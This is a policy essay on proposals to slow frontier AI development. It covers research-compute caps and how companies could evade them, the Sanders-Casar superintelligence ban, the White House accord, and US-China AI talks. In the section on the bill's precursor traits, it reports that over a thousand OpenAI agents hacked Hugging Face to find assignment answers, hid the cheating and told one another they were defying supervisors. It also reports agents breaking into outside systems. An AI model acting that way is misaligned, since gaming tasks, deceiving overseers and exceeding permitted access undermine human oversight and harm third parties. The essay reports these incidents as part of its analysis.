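The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute as verifiable now or soon. David (in Somerville) is more pessimistic about treaties. He writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the technical tools are not ready to deploy, so a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting down data centres until the tools are ready. The two assessments are compatible if an auditor can rely on a company's own logs. An American auditor with staff on site and legal authority might accept those logs after some checks, but the Chinese government would not.

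Outsiders can also compare a disclosure with independent estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division each use for research and for running models. Some of these companies rent much of their capacity, so a list of the chips a company owns would not reliably show how much compute it uses.

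### How a company could get round the cap

Like Leicht, Larsen and Dean suspect that companies could game input limits. They write that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would put companies under great pressure to cheat. They think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%. By the formula above, with labour unchanged, its research would go about 16% faster than the cap was meant to allow.

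One of the main worries for Lifland and colleagues is that a team can call capabilities work safety research, and may believe it. Their August proposal would require companies to publish what they did with their safety compute, so auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety. A company that used this compute to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors. The rule is clever, but anything useful that a company published would help developers in every country, including those with no cap.

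Customers' conversations and coding sessions also make good training data, and in Larsen and Dean's example the compute that serves customers more than doubles. They therefore count customer work towards the cap if the company trains on it. In the example, the share of customer compute used for such work falls from roughly a tenth to about a fiftieth, so the company would have to discard most of the customer data it now trains on. Auditors would find some of this hard to check, because the logs contain no transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep their data.

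A cap could also miss research done on chips outside the company. Lifland and colleagues point out that under SB 27 a start-up could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without that research counting towards the developer's cap, and the developer might then get the results. Larsen and Dean want companies to state explicitly that they do not use outside compute in this way. A false statement would then at least be a clear violation.

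Research's share of a company's compute also depends on how the company measures it. SB 27 counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company does its research on 100 new chips and everything else on 1,000 old ones. If a new chip counts as four old ones, research takes about 29% of its compute. If it counts as two, research takes about 17%. The company could therefore comply with a 20% cap by changing how it measures. Publishing the conversion rates would let outsiders notice this. Independent verification under the bill would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

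More efficient experiments are the hardest problem for the cap, because a company can develop them without cheating. In the formula above, a company that has cut its research compute from 64% to 15% can return to its old speed if its labour becomes about 3.3 times as productive, which better AI agents might achieve. The cap also gives the company a reason to look for experiments that need less compute, and the company would keep those methods after the cap ended. Regulators could lower the percentage if capabilities rose too fast, but by then the company would already have the better methods. This is a good reason to combine the cap with a waiting period, which elifland and romeo favour, because the waiting period keeps the newest agents away from the research.

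### Whether customers or researchers should give up compute for safety

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks where the compute should come from if a regulator wants a company to do more safety research. His model company starts with 50% of its compute on capabilities research, 5% on safety and 45% on serving customers. He assumes the company takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the top experts, with a 75% chance that people lose control of AI during that time. Both assumptions come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so Gan's results don't independently support that group's views.

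In the model, every month carries some hazard, the chance that a catastrophe happens if none has happened yet. The hazards add up to a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a probability of 75% means H is about 1.39. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−S). Knowledge gained early is worth more because it lowers the hazard in more months.

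Compute for safety work can come from customers, which doesn't delay new capabilities, or from capabilities research, which does. The delay gives safety knowledge longer to accumulate, but the company also spends longer with each risky model. On balance, Gan finds that a unit of safety compute removes 25% more hazard when it comes from research than when it comes from customers. However, the delay also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the research chips they could use once capabilities research is finished.

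The choice therefore depends on how much of the company's compute customers could use at that point. Above Gan's threshold of 63.5%, taking safety compute from customers sacrifices less than taking it from research, but below it some should come from research too. In his main case customers could use 95%, so all the safety compute comes from their share.

Gan then lets the regulator impose a loss on customers equal to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the company raises safety's share of its compute from 5% to 14.8% and keeps it there, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it instead starts with more than a third of its compute on safety and returns to 5% by the halfway point, the probability falls to 51%. With an initial probability of 25% instead of 75%, starting high and returning to 5% in the same way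 reduces the probability to 14%. H falls by a little under half from either starting probability.

These reductions come from moving compute from customers to safety work early. The company does not slow its research at all in this case, so the reductions do not show what a research cap would achieve.

The results also depend heavily on how well safety research works. Gan set its productivity by judgement, not measurement, so that a twelve-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If safety research were less than about 16% as productive as that, slowing capabilities research would by itself raise the risk, because the extra time with dangerous models would add more risk than safety research removed. The main case also assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches the top-expert level, which someone who expects the worst danger to come from superintelligence will not accept.

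Whether safety compute should come from research or from customer service also depends on other assumptions. If capabilities research takes more than about 64% of compute, Gan's model takes safety compute from research however much customers could use, because a large research programme loses little speed when it gives up one percentage point. Anthropic's share is higher, at 73%, although that figure includes some compute used by free users. The result also depends heavily on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. Gan assumes that value rises with the square root of service. If it rises with the fourth root, research should contribute even when customers could use all the freed compute. The model also includes only one company, and represents its rivals by a rule that no capability may arrive more than twelve months late.

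For a company like Anthropic, then, the model gives some support to taking compute from capabilities research. It gives less support to the split in Larsen and Dean's example, where customers get more than four times as much of the freed compute as non-capabilities research does. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, it should get a larger share. Larsen and Dean's split may still be more realistic, because customers pay for the compute they use and a safety team may not have enough good experiments to use a third of a company's chips.

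### Meta's offer to shift compute

Meta has come closest to volunteering for this kind of change. Leicht reports that Mark Zuckerberg suggested the company might move more of its compute from research to serving users, and adds that cynics might say Meta is better at deploying mediocre products than making breakthroughs. Leicht sees a similar idea in David Sacks's call to spend more on products and less on a process people might not be able to control.

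Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, treats Meta as the company that could defeat any joint slowdown, since its new models have caught up with the best and Zuckerberg favours rapid progress. She argues from game theory that coordination will fail if one party does not comply. That is too strong for a cap on research computing, because Meta could meet one for commercial reasons without agreeing that AI is dangerous. But a company that moves chips from research to serving customers because that pays better can move them back when research pays better, so Zuckerberg's suggestion would be much more useful to the other companies if it specified a percentage and an auditor.

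## A US bill to ban superintelligence and the White House accord

Meta has since accepted an outside auditor, though not a percentage. On 3 December 2026 the White House named it among six companies that had agreed to hire auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Six days before the signing, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a bill to halt frontier development. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban one kind of AI, pause another until a new federal department is running, and send some violators to prison.

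### How the bill defines superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system counts as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

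The text they introduced on 23 September seems to set a higher threshold than the summary. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. A model that merely equalled a competent professional in law, programming and translation might meet the summary's definition but not this one. Neither version specifies which humans are the standard. Today's models arguably beat the average person at most written tasks, but not the best expert in every field.

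Nobody can safely test whether an AI system could overthrow a government. A regulator would have to infer the answer from tests of smaller skills, as with Karnofsky's tripwires, and would probably learn it late.

The ban has no exit condition, so Congress would have to pass another law to lift it. The prohibition proposed in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, by contrast, would end once scientists and the public agreed. Gary Marcus (2026) opposes the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* because it lacks an exit condition and because the United States would be acting alone. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, and he asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023. He could accept a temporary pause, perhaps even one of several years.

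### The precursor traits

The bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the text lists six "precursor" traits, meaning ones that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and using it only inside the company would count as deployment. Reason names two of the traits, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more:

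- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity to modify its own functions

The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which Common Dreams lists among the things the bill would prohibit.

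This approach solves a problem with the Statement on Superintelligence, since an inspector can test for most of these traits before anyone has built a superintelligence. But several of the traits are very broad. If they are read literally, a poker program that bluffs has the capacity to deceive humans, and an agent that rewrites its own instructions modifies its own functions.

Current models clearly have the hacking trait, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in the July incident, more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, so they seem to have had the deception trait too. OpenAI limits customers' use of Astra's cyber skills, but the bill covers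 possession, and OpenAI still possesses the unrestricted model.

The research trait is harder to judge. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that AI systems were completing 26% of the company's internal research and development with only high-level supervision by August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. METR attributes most of a rough doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress to AI, and a prosecutor could reasonably call that great acceleration.

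A defence lawyer could cite the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argues that delegating tasks is not the same as automating the research process. He notes that the highest level on Anthropic's scale of automation was still at 0%. He thinks people will keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential and hard to specify. By his account, no current model automates AI research. But the bill also covers models that greatly accelerate research without automating it. His argument helps the defence less there, although he also doubts that more delegation necessarily means faster progress.

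### Whether the bill would make today's AI a crime

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that by the sponsors' account the bill would outlaw the models that the leading laboratories develop today. Sanders and Casar wrote in their press release that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are among the traits listed in the bill.

Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial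 risk. A company that trains a stronger general model knows the model will probably be better at hacking, so most frontier training runs could count as reckless.

Casar had given a partial answer when he introduced the bill, telling reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and speaking hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The sponsors' summary also puts the new department in charge of supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. This implies a company could keep an existing model once its dangerous capabilities were removed.

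This only partly answers Reason. The ban on possession might apply as soon as the bill became law, before the department existed to supervise a removal. Removing an ability is also difficult, because a model that finds security holes for defenders can find them for attackers. And people who had downloaded an open model with one of the traits would possess it too. Congress could fix much of this by giving existing models a grace period and applying the ban at first only to new ones. But the sponsors' press release suggests they might want to take today's strongest models out of use. If so, the effect Reason describes is intentional rather than a drafting error.

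### The pause and the department that would end it

The temporary pause would begin at once. It covers AI systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to the sponsors' section-by-section summary, which Stan cites. PauseAI chose the same threshold. Dozens of models had already passed it by mid-2025, so the pause would cover many systems besides the few most capable.

The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The department, advised by a board of experts, would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and work with the State Department on international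 agreements to ban superintelligence.

These conditions are checkable, unlike anything in most pause proposals, but they concern the government's readiness, not the safety of AI. A department could write weak rules, and the pause would end even if alignment research had made no progress. "Fully staffed" is also an odd standard, since large agencies nearly always have vacancies.

The Department of Homeland Security took over most of its agencies about three months after President Bush signed the law creating it in November 2002, though an AI department would have few existing agencies to absorb. If the new department needed the same three months and then a year to write its rules, the pause would last roughly 15 months. With methods improving threefold a year, a training run just under the limit would by then achieve what had taken about 4 × 10^25 operations at the start. The ban on precursor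 traits would still apply to such a model, which is the best argument for having both rules.

The president would have a great deal of control over when the pause ended. A president who disliked the pause could quickly staff the department with people from the industry and have them issue brief rules, while one who wanted it to continue could leave posts empty. So although the bill specifies who decides, its effect would depend heavily on who was president.

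### Casar's narrower ban

On 6 November, the day after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In an interview released on 11 November, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against RSI would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract some Republicans.

When asked how a ban on superintelligence would work, Casar pointed to the broader bill. Reason found that the bill uses the term "superintelligence" only once and doesn't define it. The closest it comes to a definition is the precursor trait about automating or greatly accelerating research. If Casar moved that trait into a separate bill unchanged, the narrower ban might still cover current models.

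He could instead ban only the closed loop, in which AI builds its successor without people. Narayanan considers that process a more important and more tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence, even though he doubts that an intelligence explosion is near. He thinks people can stay in control without approving every task if they exercise oversight at enough points in the process, but that this could fail under full recursive self-improvement.

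It is hard to define how much human involvement is enough. A company could meet a vague requirement by employing one person to click "approve" before each training run. The law might instead require named staff to choose the research direction and review the main results in writing, but reviewers who have an hour to check a thousand experiments will approve nearly all of them.

A limit on the share of research that AI does with little supervision would be easier to state, but it would quickly become outdated. Anthropic's figure for this share rose by 25 percentage points in five months, and another five months at that pace would take it to 51% by January 2027, when the new Congress meets. Anthropic measures the figure itself, so an auditor would need access to its records.

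### What the companies promised the White House

Before the accord, companies had made commitments to the government about frontier AI without the public knowing the terms. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, urged Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind his 2 June executive order, under which federal officials review frontier systems. The signatories also wanted the government to develop it openly.

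The White House accord has produced two deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The name is confusing because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, including ordinary chatbots, while Sanders and Casar use the word for something they want to ban. The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to adopt the administration's usage, without changing the legal definition. Trump had said a week earlier that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", Roll Call reported.

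| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a halt | The bill becoming law | Nothing announced |
| What stops | Superintelligence, systems with a precursor trait, and work on systems above 10^25 operations | Nothing |
| Who takes part | Everyone under US law | Six named companies |
| Who checks | A new federal department | Auditors the companies hire |
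| What ends it | For the pause, a staffed department with rules; for the bans, only a new law | No halt to end |
| Penalty | Up to 20 years in prison, or dissolution of the company | None for breaking a voluntary promise as such |

None of the commitments Reuters described would oblige a company to stop training or using a model. If an auditor found and reported a serious fault, the company might have to act under its own safety policy. The January standards could go further, for instance by requiring a company to suspend a model's internal use until it had fixed any fault its auditor rated severe. Such a standard would be voluntary, and therefore weaker than a law.

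The accord has the clear advantage of already existing. Even Nvidia and Meta, whose chief executives oppose a coordinated slowdown, could sign it, probably because it does not require one.

### The President and Congress

Trump did not endorse a slowdown in response to the September appeals. At the United Nations on 22 September, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He said that the United States was leading China by a lot and would keep it that way, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Cappelletti observed in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that Trump's resistance to more oversight put him at odds with Amodei, Altman and Musk.

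His actions have been less consistent than his speeches. In June his administration briefly took Anthropic's best models off the market, and a week after the UN speech he signed the accord. He seems willing to intervene against a particular product and to accept promises that do not slow anyone down, but neither is evidence that he would sign a general pause.

In September, Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in early January, and the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both houses, which they won by wide margins in November. The law firm WilmerHale reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. The firm expects hearings and subpoenas.

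Those issues are not closely related to a pause on training. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also said that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well and the industry's groups badly, and that strong legislation had become much more likely. Trump would still have to sign any such legislation, or Congress would have to override his veto. An override takes two thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if all of them vote, so a pause would need many Republican votes.

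Not all of the bill's potential allies support it. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for basic inspections and safety standards agreed with China. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". On the day the sponsors announced their plan, other members of both parties introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which relies on voluntary guidelines. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed on 4 December, would require independent testing before companies use or deploy dangerous systems, and would ban only the most dangerous. This kind of safety gate may be easier to enact than an immediate pause.

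The think tank ITIF (2026) opposes the ban because more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. The ban has support from some of the people who would have to stop work. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

### What the courts might do

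A president might order a pause without Congress, but the courts could block it. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. An order to stop all large training runs would face a similar challenge unless the president could point to a law that allowed it.

A pause enacted by Congress would be easier to defend in court, because Congress can regulate businesses that sell across state lines. The weakest part of the Sanders–Casar bill is probably the phrase "could lead to". A criminal law has to give people fair notice of what it forbids, and in 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a crime presented "a serious potential risk" of injury. Researchers disagree about what could lead to superintelligence, so a defendant could argue that nobody could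 have known what was banned. The list of six traits makes this clearer, and the 10^25 limit is clearer still. A judge might therefore uphold the pause but strike down part of the ban.

### How the wording of a poll changes support for a pause

Polls have found majorities for a pause since the 2023 letter, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of profound risks to society. It then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", and 69% supported it. The same month, the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults for *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023) and included a neutral option. It estimated that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it and 20% were neutral.

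A survey of 2,444 people has a sampling error of about two percentage points, which cannot explain an 18-point gap. The neutral option probably accounts for part of the gap, since without it people with no strong view must pick a side or say they are unsure. The YouGov question also gave respondents a reason to agree, and did not mention that rivals might continue or that benefits might arrive later.

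The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only those who want it never to be developed clearly support Sanders and Casar's ban. The others might prefer a law that allows development once safety is proven.

These polls also predate the July incident and the models of 2026, so support may have changed a good deal. None included a question about prison sentences or a new cabinet department. A poll would be more useful to Congress if it described an actual bill and its drawbacks. For example, a pollster could ask half the sample about a 15-month halt to training the largest models, and the other half about the same halt "even if China does not stop".

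### Why companies cannot easily agree to slow down

American competition law bans agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to limit output is one of the clearest examples. AI companies compete on how good their next model is and how soon they release it. If five of them agreed to stop training models for six months, their customers would wait longer for better products and could argue that fixing the pace of development is like fixing prices. Private plaintiffs who win such a case receive three times their losses.

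A good motive may not save the agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be unsafe. The Supreme Court rejected this defence and held that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful should take that argument to Congress. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American car makers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. The car makers were delaying a safety improvement, whereas AI companies would be delaying a danger, but in both cases rivals agree on how fast to innovate.

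The Justice Department could tell the AI companies that it did not intend to sue, but that would not bind state governments, private plaintiffs or, in practice, the next administration. Congress could pass an exemption, and reporting any agreement to a public agency would make it harder for the companies to slip in terms on prices. The Defense Production Act is a partial model. It lets the government sponsor agreements between companies and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this provision in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic, though the aim then was to increase supply.

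The law allows companies to do more than they sometimes imply. A company can slow down alone or admit evaluators without anyone's permission, as Altman conceded in September. Rivals can also lobby together for a rule that binds them all. The six companies in the accord can each hire an auditor at little legal risk, because hiring one does not limit what they produce. They would need legal protection if the January standards included a shared limit on research.

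A law that orders every developer to stop avoids the problem, because companies that obey it have not made an agreement with each other. Hanley and Rao's suspicion of an exemption is therefore a reason to prefer a law to a private agreement. The safest legal course for a company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown is to ask Congress to impose one.

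## Whether the United States and China would slow down together

An act of Congress could stop American developers but not Chinese ones. When Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed that their governments would keep talking about AI, but they announced no agreement to slow its development.

### What Trump and Xi agreed on AI

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) list each government's account of the results. Both include the same two commitments on AI, which are to hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese list contains no limit on training, no inspections and no shared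 definition of a dangerous system. The two governments may also disagree on what to call the technology. The White House announced that both had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese list calls it AI throughout.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, lists a non-public Medicare statistics portal and a parks app in Australia among the systems that OpenAI's agents got into over the summer. If such agents broke into a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might take it for an American attack, and a call from Washington could correct them. But the published terms don't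 require either government to stop anything after the call. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not limit how many missiles they had until 1972.

The two governments began these AI talks as part of their trade negotiations, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the incident channel for the United States. Trade negotiators can make deals across subjects, such as exchanging safety rules for chips, but they are less well placed to work out how one country would check what the other's data centres are doing.

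Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Xi and Joe Biden had made a narrower agreement in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country could keep both agreements and still train the largest models it could. In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

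### China's position on slowing down

Xi took a more cautious tone than Trump, telling him that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had said after the September summit that both leaders wanted to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

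The Chinese government had already used the phrase about human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. A government that took the phrase literally might have to halt research that AI carries out without people, but it could also decide that a company meets the standard if someone monitors the logs. Xi did not mention slowing or pausing in the published account of the Shenzhen meeting, so his words are better evidence that China would discuss loss of control than that it would accept a limit.

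At least one Chinese developer has accepted a conditional halt in principle. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. As with Anthropic's policy, the company judges its own compliance.

China's draft export controls suggest that it is willing to make its AI companies register and license what they do, which a pause would also require. On 16 October the government proposed to control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but foreigners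 could still use them through websites and apps, and technology that developers have already made public is exempt. The rules would restrict where Chinese technology goes but would not slow research in China.

Each side also suspects the other's motives. In July, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, thinks that China's interest in safeguards is largely a way to reduce the American lead, and that China is unlikely to join a pause. If both are partly right, neither government will believe the other's arguments about safety until the other gives something up. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more hopeful after the presidents' first meeting of the year, in May, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation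 on AI "promising".

### How far ahead the United States is

The American lead limits how long the United States could pause alone. The usual way to measure this lead is to count the months between the release of a Chinese model and that of the first American model to reach the same score on a set of benchmarks. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many benchmarks, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

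This method compares only models that outsiders can test, and companies in both countries may have stronger unreleased ones. A Chinese model can also match an American one on benchmarks but be worse at long, messy tasks. When progress speeds up, a lead of the same length means a larger difference in ability. If American models now improve twice as fast as before, they gain as much ability in seven months as they used to gain in fourteen.

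Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at four to eight months, but they estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Both figures can be right only if Chinese progress slows to between a third and two thirds of its present speed. They expect it to slow because Chinese companies use algorithms that Americans discovered and distil American models, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger ones. Distillation is much better for approaching the world's best model than for overtaking it. The slowdown would not begin at once, though, because Chinese companies could keep learning from American models already on sale. Scher and colleagues estimate that China would catch up in about six months, which allows for little slowdown.

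A partial slowdown would use up the American lead more gradually. Suppose the lead is seven months, and Chinese progress falls to 60% of its old speed when American progress stops. China then catches up in just under 12 months. If American developers instead halve their speed, Chinese developers still have some new American models to learn from, so suppose they move at 75% of their old speed. The lead then shrinks by a quarter of a month each month and lasts 28 months. In that time American developers make the progress they would otherwise have made in 14 months, so they have delayed their models by 14 months, compared with about 12 under a complete halt. Researchers have also had better models to study along the way. These percentages are invented, but Lifland and colleagues also conclude that a slowdown in the United States alone could gain at most a year or so.

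All these estimates assume that China cannot catch up through theft. Parrack thinks American companies are a long way from being able to keep out a determined government, and so do Lifland and colleagues. If a company races to build a far better model and China then steals the weights, China has moved forward too.

### Nine times the computing power

Parrack, who works at Forethought, assumes that slowing down is good for safety and asks only whether the United States is in a strong enough position to do it. He argues that it probably is, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that the lead in months is the wrong measure.

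A leading American company has a smaller compute advantage over its Chinese counterpart, about 3.5 to 1. More chips let it run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but research does not speed up in proportion. Parrack estimates that when both sides have equally good models, 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the speed, which is close to the square root of 3.5. The United States could therefore give up some of its lead to work on safety and security, then match the pace of Chinese research with only a fraction of its own chips. Or it could use twice as much compute for research as China does, and so increase its lead while slowing down.

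The rest of the chips would run AI for businesses and the armed forces. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. Parrack calls this something of a minimum. If China had one unit of compute to the United States' nine and used half of it for research, and the United States only matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left and China would have 0.5, a 17-fold difference.

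Parrack also doubts that racing is as fast as it looks. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has had to notify more than 100 organisations about what its agents did. He compares a steadier pace to distance runners saving their strength. The comparison is fair for delays that more careful work would have prevented, but it does not show that a company could cut its research compute by two thirds and lose nothing.

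Parrack considers three ways his argument could fail. China might pool its computing power when the United States cannot, export controls might fail while the United States is slowing down, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

Pooling matters because companies build the models, and the nine-to-one ratio compares countries. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. An American company with a fifth of the US total has 1.8 units, and the comparable Chinese company, by Parrack's ratio, has about 0.5. The table shows the American company's research speed as a multiple of the Chinese speed, assuming speed rises with the square root of research compute.

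| Share of compute spent on research | Chinese companies work separately | China pools all its compute |
|---|---|---|
| The same in both countries | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| American company 19%, China 50% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The 19% comes from Larsen and Dean's example of a research cap, in which an American company could withstand either the cap or Chinese companies pooling their compute, but would fall behind if both happened. Pooling is hard because the chips are of different types and in different places, and rival companies would have to share their methods. American companies could respond by pooling their own research, although they would need protection from competition law. The simplest response is to set the cap relative to China's total research compute and raise it if Chinese companies start pooling.

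The danger from failed export controls is larger. If China's compute quadrupled while America's stayed the same, the national ratio would fall to 2.25 to 1, and a leading American company would have slightly fewer chips than its Chinese counterpart. For now the controls are getting tighter. In November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in other countries. According to Bessent, the best chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, and it was ordering few of them while it tried to build its own. He thought China was "probably many years behind", though he was also defending the policy. If the controls failed, the American industry would lose its advantage even at full speed, and a slowdown would only leave it less time to respond.

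To avoid losing the lead by accident, Lifland and colleagues would have the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. The United States would have to notice in time, which is hard if the best Chinese model has not been released. If American developers were six months behind but could do research 1.9 times as fast as their rivals, they would gain 0.9 months every month and catch up in just under seven months. But that multiple applies only when both sides have equally good models, and a leader whose AI does most of its research could pull away from a rival with more chips. The compute advantage is therefore a good reason to think the United States can risk slowing down before AI takes over research, but a weaker one afterwards.

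### AI breakout time

Another way to decide how much slack there is comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The negotiators let Iran keep some activities that could contribute to a bomb, but limited its programme so that, if it broke the deal, it would need at least a year to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon. This period, called the breakout time, was two or three months before the deal.

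Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of an old type, each of which does roughly one unit a year, so enriching enough for a bomb would have taken about a year. The deal also limited Iran's stock of partly enriched uranium, because a larger stock would have shortened that time. Inspectors visited often enough to notice a breach early, so other governments would have had the rest of the year to respond.

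In an AI version, chips take the place of centrifuges, and existing models take the place of partly enriched uranium. The signatories would define a dangerous ability, such as a model improving itself without people or helping someone release a new virus. They would then limit models and chips so that even a skilled and well-funded team would need a set time to build a model with that ability. One version sets this time at two to three years, to leave about one year even if the estimate were badly wrong. A limit just below the dangerous level would not be enough, because someone who cheated could reach that level before anyone noticed.

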